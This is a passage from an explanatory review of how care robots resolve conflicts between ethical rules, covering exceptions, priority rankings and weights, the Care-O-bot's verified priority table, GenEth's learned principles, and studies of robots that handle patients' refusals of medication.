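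Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried the tool on rule sets with deliberate faults. Each group had 25 minutes per task and used the tool on one rule set, then worked on the other without it.

| Rule set | Without the language model | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| ALMI | 2 of 4 resolved in 25 minutes | 4 of 4 in 12½ minutes |
| Forest drone | 2 of 4 resolved in 25 minutes | 4 of 4 in 25 minutes |

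The results are encouraging, but there were only two groups, so a difference between them in skill or tiredness could explain much of the gap. Participants also reported problems with the syntax of the suggested rules.

A bigger limitation is that Kleijwegt and colleagues measured progress by whether the checker still reported conflicts. In the example of the fall, the rule writers could delete the ban, and the robot would call emergency support after every minor stumble. They could instead add "unless the emergency level is below 2" to the duty, and the robot would no longer have to call after falls it rates as minor, even when that rating is wrong. The checker would report no conflict after either change. Choosing between them requires someone who knows how often the user stumbles and how accurately the robot rates falls.

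### Whether the list of exceptions ever ends

People usually add an exception because they have thought of a case where the rule gives the wrong result, and there may always be more such cases. The exception for distress could itself need an exception, for a user who is distressed because people can see in.

Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that no set of rules could describe what a person should do in every conceivable situation. Turing gave the example of a driver who has rules for red and green lights and then meets a faulty signal showing both. The driver may decide that stopping is safest, but that decision could cause another difficulty later.

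The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends particularism, the view that a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. For example, a user's "yes" is normally a reason to go ahead, but it carries little weight if the user is confused and agrees to everything. If Dancy is right, even a very long list of exceptions would not capture how moral reasons work.

Townsend and colleagues draw on Dancy for their notion of a defeater, the consideration that an "unless" clause expresses. A defeater may supply an opposing reason. If a robot is asked to open the curtains, for example, the user's being undressed is a reason not to. A stronger kind, which they take from the philosopher John Pollock, breaks the link between the reason and the conclusion. If the request came from the television, the robot has no reason to open the curtains.

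Some researchers treat rules as defaults, which hold unless something defeats them. They don't claim that anyone can list every exception, and they add that applying principles always involves judgement. A default can be used before anyone has thought of every exception, and its writers can add more later. The weakness is that the robot also follows the default in cases nobody thought of, where it will sometimes be wrong. A human carer may notice that a situation is unusual and stop to think, but a robot that only checks its list of exceptions will carry on following the rule.

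A more practical approach is to check whether the rules are sufficient to prevent a stated list of concerns, as N-Check's insufficiency check does. One concern can cover many exceptions. For example, the concern "the curtains open while the user is undressed" covers requests from the user, requests from visitors and a timer that opens the curtains at eight. Somebody still has to think of the concern, but that is easier than predicting every way it could arise.

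There is some evidence that automated checks help people decide when to stop writing rules. In the study with GPT-4, Feng and colleagues had a lawyer and a doctor write rules for Casper, a robot that supports people with dementia at home. Without automated checks, the pair wrote 57 rules, which contained 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. They then wrote rules for a different system with the checks, and became more confident that they had written enough. They wished they had also had the checks for Casper.

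Designers can also limit the number of exceptions by giving the robot less to do. Turing and Dancy were concerned with human conduct in general, but a robot that only opens curtains and calls for help will meet far fewer kinds of situation. Calinescu and colleagues warn that telling subtly different situations apart can take a prohibitive amount of computing power, which is a practical reason to keep the list of exceptions short.

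If the list still cannot be made good enough, they would cancel the robot. Their reasons include disagreement among the rule writers, a capability the team cannot build or afford, and a robot that is no longer useful without its risky capabilities. ALMI's fall rule could face this test if no affordable sensor can tell an unconscious person from one who is silently refusing help. The team could then drop the exception and have the robot call after every fall. This needs no new sensor, but it overrides everyone who would have refused.

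## Priorities: deciding which rule gives way

A priority settles which of two rules the robot should break if it cannot keep both. Unlike an exception, which deals with one foreseen clash, it leaves both rules as they are. If a designer ranked the privacy rule above the duty to open the curtains on request, the robot would leave the curtains closed whenever the two rules clashed, and the request rule would not need an "unless" clause.

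### Rankings, partial orders and weights

The simplest form of priority is a strict ranking of the rules from most to least important. The robot compares two plans by the top rule first, and uses the second rule only if the plans do equally well on the first. Dictionaries order words in the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

A strict ranking gives every rule a place, even when nobody has a view about where it belongs. It is hard to say whether using the user's preferred title matters more than keeping the record of household items up to date. A partial order lets the designer leave such pairs unranked. Andrea Censi and colleagues developed this idea for self-driving cars in 2019 under the name "rulebooks". In a rulebook, each rule $r$ gives a plan $x$ a number $r(x)$ for how badly the plan breaks it. Plan $x$ is at least as good as plan $y$ if

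$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is an } r' \text{ ranked above } r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

This means that $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, it does better on a higher one. Suppose safety ranks above both privacy and obedience, but those two are not ranked against each other. If an undressed user asks for the curtains to be opened, opening them is worse for privacy and leaving them closed is worse for obedience, so neither plan is at least as good as the other. If the user is also about to walk across a dark room, opening the curtains is the better plan because it does better on safety.

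The third form gives each rule a numerical weight. For each plan, the robot multiplies the weight of each broken rule by the size of the breach, and also by the probability of the breach if it is uncertain. It then adds up the results and picks the plan with the lowest total.

Lawyers have long used three maxims to decide which of two conflicting rules gives way. The higher rule prevails over the lower, the more specific over the more general, and the later over the earlier. For a care robot, a statute would prevail over the user's settings, and today's instruction over last week's. A program can test whether one rule is more specific than another by checking whether it applies in only some of the cases the other covers, and in no others. This test doesn't settle the curtain conflict, where the robot is asked to open the curtains while the user is undressed. The privacy rule also applies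 when an undressed user has requested nothing, and the request rule also applies when the user is dressed, so neither is more specific.

The maxims that a later rule overrides an earlier one and that a specific rule overrides a general one can also conflict. Suppose a user tells the robot in March never to wake her before nine, and in June the care home adds a rule that the robot must offer every resident breakfast at eight. The June rule is later, but the March rule is more specific. Courts usually let the specific rule stand unless the later one was clearly meant to replace it, and a robot cannot tell from the two rules alone whether it was.

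### Thirty small breaches against one small risk

A ranking and a weighted sum can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a user at risk of falling wants her bedroom door shut at night. The robot can open the door once a night to check on her, which breaches her privacy slightly each time, or it can listen from the hall, which adds a 1 in 1,000 chance over the month that it will miss a fall. A ranking that places safety above privacy favors opening the door, because that lowers the risk of missing a fall. A weighted sum favors listening if each check has a weight of 1 and a missed fall has a weight of 10,000, because 30 nightly checks add up to 30, while the added risk of a missed fall comes to 10 (10,000 × 1/1,000).

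| Plan | Look-ins in a month | Added chance of a missed fall | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look in | 30 | none | 30 × 1 = 30 |
| Listen | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 |

The weighted sum favours listening. A strict ranking with safety above privacy favours looking in, because listening is riskier and the robot considers privacy only when the plans are equally safe. It would still favour looking in if the robot had to open the door 3,000 times, or if the added risk from listening were one in a billion. A designer can soften this by treating risks below some threshold as zero. But a risk just above the threshold still outweighs any number of look-ins, so a tiny difference in risk can reverse the robot's choice.

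The weighted sum avoids that extreme, but it depends on a number that nobody can measure. If a missed fall weighs 50,000 instead of 10,000, the penalty for listening is 50 and the robot looks in instead. In the rulebook framework, the designer can rank safety above privacy where the case is clear and leave other pairs unranked, but the robot then needs another way to choose between those.

### A cleaning robot that suspends its norms

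In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) build weights into a robot's planning. They model the robot and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. They write each norm as a temporal logic formula and give it a weight.

At every step, the robot chooses an action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it. A small automaton tracks each norm. When the robot suspends a norm, the automaton stays where it is, as if the step had not happened, and the robot pays the norm's weight. A suspension $t$ steps ahead costs only $\gamma^t$ times the weight, where $\gamma = 0.99$. If $W_t$ is the total weight of the norms suspended at step $t$, the cost of a plan is

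$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, W_t.$$

The program then looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected penalty, so the robot tends to suspend the least important norms, and for as short a time as possible.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried this on a simulated vacuum cleaner that shares two rooms with a person. It has up to four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
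| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

Even with cleaning as its only norm, the robot can't always comply, because the person keeps making a mess and the battery runs down. It takes breaks to recharge, since a flat battery would mean never cleaning again. The other three scenarios set norms against each other:

| Situation | Cost of each option | What the robot does |
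|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot dries up in three steps | wait: 2.97; vacuum: 200 | waits |
| Broken glass that would damage the robot and injure the person | leave it for one step: at least 5,001; vacuum: 200 | vacuums |
| The same glass, but the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone | warn and leave the glass: 103.96; vacuum: 200 | interrupts the call and leaves the glass |

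In the second scenario, the probability that the person changes rooms is 0.125 at each step, so the penalty for leaving the glass is $1 + 0.125 \times 40{,}000 = 5{,}001$. In the third, the robot needs one step to reach the person, and the probability that the person is still on the phone is 0.8. The penalty for interrupting is $5 \times 0.99 \times 0.8 = 3.96$, and the penalty for never cleaning up the glass is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$.

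The last result is odd because the robot leaves broken glass on the floor forever to avoid damaging itself once. It does so because future breaches are discounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total penalty for a lifetime of neglected cleaning can never exceed 100, which is less than the 200 for damage. If $\gamma$ were 0.995, the penalty would be 200 for the same neglect and about 4 for the interruption, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. The robot's choice therefore depends on a technical setting that few ethicists would think to question. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that it is debatable whether future breaches should count for less, but they need discounting or something like it to keep the total finite.

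The weights also make the robot treat damage to itself as just as bad as a one-in-200 chance of injuring someone ($0.005 \times 40{,}000 = 200$), though the scenarios do not show this. A care provider might well object to that trade-off. Kasenberg and Scheutz also describe a combined scheme, in which the robot ranks its norms first and uses weights only among norms of equal rank, but their simulation uses weights alone.

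The method needs exact probabilities for everything the person might do, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. Each norm can be either kept or suspended, so ALMI's 39 rules would allow $2^{39}$ (about 550 billion) combinations at every step.

### Planning for the least bad breach

Jana Tumova and colleagues had used a similar idea in 2013, which they called least-violating planning. Their robot can't reach its goal without breaking some safety rules, so the program looks for a route that breaks only the least important ones, for the shortest time. As Kasenberg and Scheutz describe it, the method also lets automata skip steps for a penalty, but it assumes that actions always have the expected result. The best plan is then the path through a graph with the lowest total penalty, which computers can find quickly. A robot could plan a route to a bedside this way if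 its rules forbid both driving over a wet floor and passing through a roommate's half of the room, but it could not plan for the possibility that the roommate stands up and blocks the way.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes earlier work in which researchers studied a program that controls an autonomous vehicle. They proved that the program never carries out a plan it has identified as unethical if it has an ethical one, and that otherwise it picks the "least unethical" plan available. The proof covers only how the program acts on the information it has, so it does not protect against a faulty sensor or a bad ranking.

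Maximum realizability brings back the environment as an opponent. Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2019), in *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, divide the rules into hard ones, which the robot must obey whatever the environment does, and soft ones, which it should obey as far as possible. For a soft rule that some condition $s$ should always hold, they distinguish four levels of success:

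| Level | Formula | What it means if $s$ is "the robot is out of the bedroom" |
|---|---|---|
| Best | $G s$ | it never enters |
| Second | $F G s$ | it may enter for a while, but eventually stays out for good |
| Third | $G F s$ | it may keep entering, but always comes out again |
| Worst | none of these | eventually it goes in and stays there |

The program searches for a controller with a limited number of internal states and raises the limit if necessary. For each limit, it translates the task into a type of logic puzzle called MaxSAT, for which solvers already exist. The solution must satisfy every hard clause and should satisfy soft clauses with as much total weight as possible. Dimitrova and colleagues prove that some controller of limited size is optimal, but the theoretical limit is so large that in practice the search has to stop before reaching it. They tested the method on robot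 navigation and on sharing electricity among more users than the generators can supply.

One advantage is that the designer learns which level each soft rule reached, which a single weighted total would hide. But the levels describe behaviour over an infinite future, so they are too coarse for many care rules. A robot that opens the curtains on an undressed user a thousand times and then stops for good still reaches the second level. Designers should make such privacy rules hard or count each breach.

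### Doing one's best without a winning strategy

In 2021, Benjamin Aminof, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Sasha Rubin proposed a different response to unrealizable rules, which is to use a best-effort strategy. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every behaviour of the environment that the other can handle, and at least one more. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy dominates it. Such a strategy always exists, and in the worst case finding one is no harder than looking for a winning strategy. If the rules are realizable, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones.

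The curtain game, in which the robot has no winning strategy, is an example. A robot that opens the curtains as soon as the user is dressed succeeds whenever a robot that waits until minute 30 would, and also when the user gets dressed and then undresses again. Opening the curtains promptly therefore dominates waiting, without any assumption about how long the user takes to dress.

But if the user is still undressed at minute 30, the robot has to break a rule, and best effort doesn't help it choose which. Under the definition, success is all or nothing, so once success is impossible, every strategy counts as equally good, including one that breaks all the rules. A designer therefore needs best effort to avoid conflicts where possible and priorities to resolve the rest.

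### The Care-O-bot's table of priorities

The Care-O-bot is a commercial robot butler that operates in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a suburban house fitted with sensors. *The fridge door is open*, by Dixon, Webster and colleagues, describes how the robot chooses what to do. A database holds 31 behaviours, each with conditions, a list of actions and a priority from 0 to 90. The robot performs one behaviour at a time, so when the conditions for several are met, it picks the one with the highest priority. If two have the same priority, it picks whichever the software loaded first, and the loading order is random.

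Some behaviours are also marked as interruptible, which means that the robot abandons them as soon as a more important one is due.

| Behaviour | Priority | Interruptible? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the doorbell | 80 | no |
| Answer the doorbell | 70 | no |
| Tell the user the fridge door is open | 60 | no |
| Remind the user about the 5 pm medication | 50 | yes |
| Go to the kitchen, the sofa or the table | 40 | yes |
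| Suggest watching television together | 30 | yes |

The open-fridge announcement therefore has higher priority than the medication reminder and can interrupt it. The designers may have had a good reason, since the announcement is short and the reminder might follow it. But a late reminder could harm the user.

Dixon and colleagues translated the behaviours by hand into input for a model checker called NuSMV and tested seven properties.

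| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the fridge door is open and the user has not been told, the robot eventually says so | false |
| The same, once the robot has selected that behaviour | true |
| If the user sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually gets there | false |
| The same, once the robot has selected that behaviour | false |
| If the user has the television on and the robot hasn't suggested watching together for an hour, it eventually does | false |
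| If the robot starts to raise its tray, it finishes | true |
| If the fridge alert falls due while the robot is on its way to the kitchen, it stops | true |

Dixon and colleagues had predicted all seven results. The four failures come from the priorities themselves, because something more important can always come first or interrupt. Once the robot has selected the fridge announcement, it is certain to finish it, but the trip to the kitchen can be interrupted. The model lets the doorbell ring at any moment and any number of times, so some of the days that produce failures would never happen in a real house. To show that the robot carries out an order on a normal day, the designers would have to assume, for example, that the doorbell is sometimes silent.

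An earlier check of the same robot had a more reassuring result. In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015) used another model checker, SPIN, and found that the robot always eventually goes to the kitchen when told to. In their first model, the simulated user did one of six things each hour and the doorbell never rang. They then recorded a real person living in the house for four days and 11 hours and used the log to make the simulated user more realistic. The requirement still held. Whether the robot was found to obey an order therefore depended on which events the researchers included in their models.

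Webster and colleagues also report that the robot always reminds the user about medication at 5 pm. The formula they checked is weaker, because it states only that at 5 pm the robot will eventually register that medicine is due, not that it will tell the user. None of the seven properties in the other study covers the reminder either, although the ranking matters most for this behaviour.

The researchers change the database as they add new behaviours, and each new priority can affect every behaviour ranked below it. Gainer wrote a program, described in *Verification for a Robotic Assistant*, that translates the rules and their priorities into NuSMV input, which makes the checks easier to repeat after each change.

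### Learning a ranking from ethicists

Somebody typed the Care-O-bot's priorities into a table as numbers. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a robot's ranking to come instead from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. With the roboticist Vincent Berenz, they built an eldercare robot on this basis and tested it in simulation and as a real machine (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018, *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*).

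The method starts from Ross's prima facie duties, which have no fixed order of priority. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, note that defenders of this view think it is obvious which duty should prevail in particular cases. Their software, GenEth, collects such cases and looks for a principle that fits all of them. Each case compares two actions. An ethicist scores how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, and the software records the differences between the two actions' scores.

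GenEth's published worked example is about a car that can take control from its driver. In one of its six training cases, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the ethicists say the car should not intervene. In another, the driver is speeding for no apparent reason, and they say it should. GenEth starts with a principle that accepts any action over any other, then tightens it step by step until it rejects every wrong answer and still accepts every right one. One clause of the final principle allows the car to take over if this improves speed-keeping by at least one degree and makes the prevention of harm no more than one degree worse. That clause covers the second case but not the first, where taking over would make the prevention of harm two degrees worse.

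If an ethicist gives opposite answers to two cases with identical scores, the software reports a contradiction. The ethicist then has to change an answer, add a duty that distinguishes the cases, or use a finer scale.

The eldercare robot has six actions and seven duties. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, set out the robot's principle in full and work through a case in which a patient has refused to take medication after a reminder from the robot. A score of 1 means that an action satisfies a duty to some degree, −1 that it violates the duty to some degree, and −2 that it violates the duty a great deal. The two duties about interaction and immobility score 0 throughout.

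| Action | Keeping commitments | Staying ready | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that it will tell an overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for another task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind again | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

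Adding up each row would give warning, looking for a task and charging the same score, −1. The learned principle has ten clauses, and one action is preferable to another if at least one clause holds. Warning is preferable to notifying because it intrudes less on the patient's autonomy and does equally well on everything else. It is preferable to looking for another task because one clause puts avoiding harm first, provided that the action is no more than two degrees worse at doing good. Warning is exactly two degrees worse, so the clause holds and the robot warns the patient.

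Earlier in the same episode, before the patient has heard any reminder, reminding takes priority. The slides of Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* show a situation in which reminding is the only action that keeps the robot's commitments, and the robot chooses it.

The ten clauses amount to a partial order that depends on degrees. Applying them to pairs of actions that differ on only two duties gives these results:

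| One action is better on | The other is better on | Which is preferable |
|---|---|---|
| avoiding harm, by 1 | autonomy, by any amount | the one that avoids harm |
| autonomy, by 1 | doing good, by 1 | the one that respects autonomy |
| autonomy, by 1 | doing good, by 2 | no clause applies |
| avoiding harm, by 1 | preventing immobility, by 1 | each is preferable to the other |
| avoiding harm, by any amount | preventing immobility, by 2 | the one that prevents immobility |

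Liao and colleagues say that when some clauses favor one action and others favor the alternative, the principle gives no ethical reason to choose either. The last row is more worrying because it would have the robot get a patient moving even if another action would spare the patient far more harm. The robot may never face such a choice, since that depends on the scores its actions receive, but someone should check that clause before relying on it.

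The clauses also do not always produce a transitive ranking, although Anderson and Anderson describe a principle as a transitive relation, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Suppose A respects autonomy one degree more than B but does one degree less good, and B compares with C in the same way. Then A beats B and B beats C, but no clause ranks A against C. A program that sorts actions by such comparisons could give different results depending on the actions' initial order.

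The robot's choice depends as much on the scores as on the principle. A decision tree assigns the scores, based on examples from the project's ethicist. If the ethicist had judged that warning and notifying intrude equally on the patient's autonomy, the two actions would tie, and the robot might report the patient without a warning.

The Andersons also compared GenEth's answers with those of five ethicists, who each answered 28 questions across four domains. The ethicists agreed with the software on 123 of the 140 answers, or 88%. About 60% of the questions came from cases used in training, and one of the ethicists had worked on the project, so the result is limited evidence of how well GenEth handles new cases.

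### Priorities compared with exceptions

A rule writer adds exceptions one clash at a time, whereas a strict ranking of ALMI's 39 rules settles all 741 pairs at once. But nobody will have thought about most of those pairs. In the Care-O-bot's table, somebody may have compared the fridge and medication rules when ranking them, or may have set each rule's priority separately.

If two rules conflict in a way nobody foresaw and no exception applies, the robot has no instruction about which to follow unless the rules are ranked. A ranking always produces an answer, though not necessarily a good one. This helps in emergencies, when hesitation is often the worst choice. It helps less in everyday matters, where a robot can stop and report the conflict with little harm, and the designers can learn from the report.

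Exceptions work better when circumstances can reverse the order of two rules. An open fridge matters more than a late vitamin tablet but less than a late heart tablet. A single priority number for "medication reminder" cannot represent both cases, although two separate behaviours with their own numbers could. The learned principle handles such cases better than a fixed table because it compares degrees, but it needs reliable scores for every action in every situation.

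A tool such as N-Check takes exceptions into account because they change the rules themselves. Priorities stay outside the rules, and the SLEEC pattern has no place for them, so the checker will keep reporting conflicts that the designer considers settled. Somebody then has to confirm that the ranking gives an acceptable answer for each reported conflict, which is tedious but can reveal pairs of rules nobody had considered.

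When a duty gives way, the person it was meant to serve is the most affected by what happens to it. A priority leaves the duty in force, so the robot may still have to explain the breach or carry out the duty late, whereas an exception cancels the duty and the robot owes nothing further unless the exception clause adds a new duty. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, the robot incurs a penalty at every step while a norm is suspended, so it has a reason to return to the norm as soon as it can.

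The Care-O-bot drops some orders without telling the user. If the user sends it to the sofa and the fridge alert takes over, one step of the alert deletes the goal of going to the sofa. The robot announces that the fridge door is open and offers to go to the kitchen or wait, but it neither mentions the sofa nor goes there afterwards. Keeping the goal and adding a sentence such as "I'll come to the sofa in a minute" would take very little work.

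### Who sets the order

Anderson and Anderson would leave the order of priority among rules to ethicists. They argue that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another, and that a machine should not make decisions on which ethicists have no consensus. This is a sensible limit on what a robot should decide alone, but a care robot can't always abstain. When a patient refuses medication, doing nothing is also a decision, and ethicists may disagree about it.

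Ethicists have no special authority over how a person weighs her own privacy against her own safety. A user who wants her bedroom door shut may know that the robot could miss a fall, and accept that risk. Her priorities should count for more than a designer's as long as she understands the choice and is the only one at risk, but for less when a fire threatens the neighbours or a roommate's privacy is at stake. The maxim that the higher rule prevails suggests a workable division, in which the law and the care provider rank the duties that protect other people and the user ranks those that protect only her.

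Some pairs of options may still have no order. If two options are equally good, a slight improvement to one should make it the better option. If it does not, the two are incomparable rather than equal. For example, no clause of the eldercare robot's principle applies when one action is better on autonomy by one degree and the other does two degrees more good. Raising the first action's advantage to two degrees does not change this.

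That gap may exist only because nobody gave GenEth a suitable case, and further cases would then close it. But if ethicists still could not agree on those cases, any number a designer entered would be made up. A partial order can at least record that the question is open. The robot must still do something, and its designer should choose deliberately whether it acts at random, follows a habit or asks the user. In the Care-O-bot, the outcome depends on the order in which the software loads its files.

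## When the user asks, refuses or changes their mind

When two options are tied, a designer can have the robot ask the user, but the answer has no effect unless a rule specifies what it changes. Rule writers can specify this in several ways that look alike in English but lead to different conflicts.

### What a request can do

Suppose the user is in the bathroom and calls to the robot, "Come in." Let $r$ stand for the call, $e$ for the robot entering, and $c$ for an invitation being in force. $F_{[0,2]}$ means "at some time in the next two minutes".

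| What the call does | Rule | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a duty | $G(r \rightarrow F_{[0,2]}\,e)$ | the robot enters within two minutes of the call |
| Lifts a ban | $G(e \rightarrow c)$ | the robot enters only while an invitation is in force |
| Gives a reason | ignoring $r$ adds a cost $w$ to a plan | the robot weighs the call against everything else |

A safety rule might also forbid the robot from entering while the floor is wet. If the call creates a duty to enter and the floor stays wet for two minutes, the robot has to break one of the rules. If the call only lifts a ban on entering, there is no conflict, because the robot can stay out without breaking any rule.

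The ban on entering the bathroom uninvited can conflict with a rule that requires the robot to reach a fallen person within a minute. If a user falls in the bathroom and lies there silently, the robot can't reach them in time without breaking the ban.

If a user's call is only a reason to be weighed against others, it cannot make the rules contradict each other, so a consistency checker will find no conflict even if the weights are badly chosen. The designers must also decide whether five calls count five times as much as one. If they do, a persistent user's calls can outweigh almost any other rule, but otherwise the robot treats a desperate fifth call like the first.

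The versions also differ when the user calls "Come in" and a minute later "No, stay out". The duty from the first call still requires the robot to enter by minute 2. If "stay out" creates a duty as well, the user's own two requests conflict. The rule needs a way for the user to cancel, which we can write as $z$:

$$G\bigl(r \rightarrow F_{[0,2]}(e \lor z)\bigr)$$

Under the ban, cancelling makes $c$ false, so the robot must stay out again. But if the robot is already inside, the ban has no effect, because it governs only entering. A separate rule has to make the robot leave.

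In ordinary speech, "Come in" both lifts the ban on entering and creates a duty to enter. It helps to write the permission and the duty as two rules because they end at different times. The duty ends when the robot enters, while the permission might last until the user has finished washing.

An "unless" clause handles changing consent poorly, because the robot checks the condition only when the rule's trigger occurs. Giving and withdrawing consent therefore need to be events with their own rules.

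### A patient refuses medication

A robot tells a patient that a tablet is due, and the patient refuses it. Whether the refusal causes a conflict depends on the robot's duty.

| Duty | What the robot must do | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Remind | say that the dose is due | it has already complied |
| Report | tell a nurse about the refusal | it can comply, perhaps against the patient's wishes |
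| Ensure | see that the patient takes the dose | it can comply only by persuasion or force |

A robot that cannot force anyone cannot fulfil a duty to ensure that a patient complies. Giving it the means to force the patient would let it fulfil the duty, but the duty would then directly conflict with the patient's right to refuse.

A patient who refuses a tablet may mind being reported more than taking it, especially if the report goes to a relative, so reporting may not be the mild compromise it appears to be. Reporting is easier to justify when the drug is important.

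Whether a robot should accept a refusal depends on whether the patient understands the risk, as well as on the amount of harm. For example, two patients with diabetes might refuse the same insulin injection and face the same danger. The first has had enough of needles and has decided to accept the risk of ending up in hospital. The second has forgotten that she has diabetes, so she has not knowingly accepted that risk.

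Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person has the capacity to make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate their decision. Adults are presumed to have capacity, and an unwise choice does not prove otherwise. Capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time, so a permanent "lacks capacity" entry in a care robot's settings would be wrong for many of the user's decisions.

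A robot could ask the patient what she expects to happen if she skips the dose and pass on her answer, but a person should judge what the answer shows. This is the best argument for requiring the robot to report a refusal when the drug is critical, because the report brings in somebody who can assess the patient. Reporting makes sense for both patients, but it makes no sense for the robot to force either of them to take the drug. The first patient is entitled to refuse, and for the second, someone has to work out what is in her best interests, which may be to offer the dose again later.

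### Mapping the decision in advance

In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) work through a hypothetical refusal using a decision ladder, a diagram from research on how people make decisions at work. The left side goes up from an alert, through gathering information, to a diagnosis of the situation. At the top, the decision-maker compares the options with the overall goals. The right side goes down through tasks and procedures to an action.

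Safety researcher Jens Rasmussen distinguished the ladder's three levels in 1983. Skill-based behaviour is automatic, rule-based behaviour follows stored rules, and knowledge-based behaviour involves reasoning about goals and consequences. Townsend and Parnell's team assign the lower two levels to the robot and the top one to people. The robot detects that a dose is due, tells the user, registers the refusal and looks up what kind of drug it is. Doctors, carers and patients have decided beforehand whether preventing harm or respecting autonomy comes first. The team proposes that they should make this choice fairly by using John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", imagining that they do not know whether they will be the patient.

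The result is a ladder with four ways down, each of which becomes a rule:

| Medication | Circumstance | What the robot does after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | high urgency, such as an inhaler | administers it and calls support immediately |
| Critical | lower urgency, such as an antibiotic | administers it and calls support, with a two-hour allowance |
| Not critical | fewer than ten refusals | does not administer it, and counts the refusal |
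| Not critical | ten refusals | calls support and resets the count |

Despite the paper's title, the interaction with the user has very little effect on the outcome, which depends on the type of drug once a refusal has started the process.

The formal versions of these rules differ from the wording in ways that matter:

- In words, moderately urgent medication gets the two-hour allowance. In the formal rule, the exception applies only when the urgency is below medium, so a moderately urgent drug has to be given within a minute.
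- In words, the robot stands off for two hours before it administers the drug. The formal rule says "within 2 h", which also permits it to do so at once.
- In words, the robot does not administer a non-critical drug. The formal rule only requires it to count the refusal, and contains no prohibition.

The last gap is the most serious, because a robot that gave a vitamin tablet to an unwilling user and added one to the counter would still obey the formal rule.

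The rules also have no measure of a patient's capacity to make decisions, so a clear-headed adult who refuses insulin gets it anyway. They treat administering the drug and calling support as a single event, so the robot cannot call for help without also giving the drug. If these were separate events, a better rule could have the robot call a clinician at once and withhold the drug until the patient agrees or the clinician takes over.

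Townsend and colleagues present the ladder as a way to record a choice and do not claim that the choice in their example is correct. They had not yet put the case to doctors, carers or patients, and suggest interviews as the next step.

### How people judge a robot that overrides a refusal

*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments that used a story set in 2035. A doctor orders a nurse to make sure an unwilling patient takes medication. The nurse is a human or a robot, and either forces the patient to take it or respects the refusal. Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's conduct on ten items, from 1 to 7.

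| Participants analysed | What else varied | How much lower the robot scored than the human after using force |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 | whether the nurse was competent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
| 267 | whether the patient died the next day | 0.56 if the patient lived, 0.70 if not |
| 500 | whether the doctor was a human or an AI | 1.44 |

The last figure is probably the sum of the gaps for the two kinds of doctor, which would make each about 0.7. If the gap were really 1.44, that test result would mean the answers were about twice as spread out as in the other experiments.

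People therefore judged forced medication more harshly when a robot did it, and competence, luck and the type of doctor did not account for the difference. When the nurse respected the refusal, people generally rated robots and humans about the same. They also mostly preferred nurses who respected the refusal, but they rated an incompetent human nurse 0.35 points higher for obeying the doctor than for disobeying. They did not rate an incompetent robot higher for obeying.

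Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of a moral principle. Their story does not quite establish this, because in it the nurse respects the patient and disobeys the doctor in the same act. As the researchers also mention, people may simply dislike forced medication. The story also makes it fairly easy to side with the patient, because the nurse has reason to think the medication is not absolutely necessary. Participants did not rate a nurse who reported the refusal, or one who withheld insulin from a confused patient. Laakasuo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Vanderelst and Willems, in which people's views depended on how ill the patient was and on whether the robot repeated its request or used force.

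The team also interviewed 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, of nine Finnish care homes about the version in which the robot uses force. Many were so troubled by the loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. When the interviewer asked about a human nurse instead, some thought force would be worse from someone who understood what they were doing. Others would have preferred the human, who could at least ask the doctor for the reason and pass it on. Two thirds held the doctor or the programmer responsible for what the robot did.

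Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, tested a similar refusal with 524 participants and eight versions of the story. They varied whether the carer was a human or a robot, whether it respected the refusal, and whether it stressed the benefits of taking the drug or the harm of not taking it. Participants again found it more acceptable to respect the refusal, but they thought the carer who did so was warmer, less competent and less trustworthy. A robot that respects refusals may therefore lose some of its users' confidence.

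### Withdrawing consent halfway through

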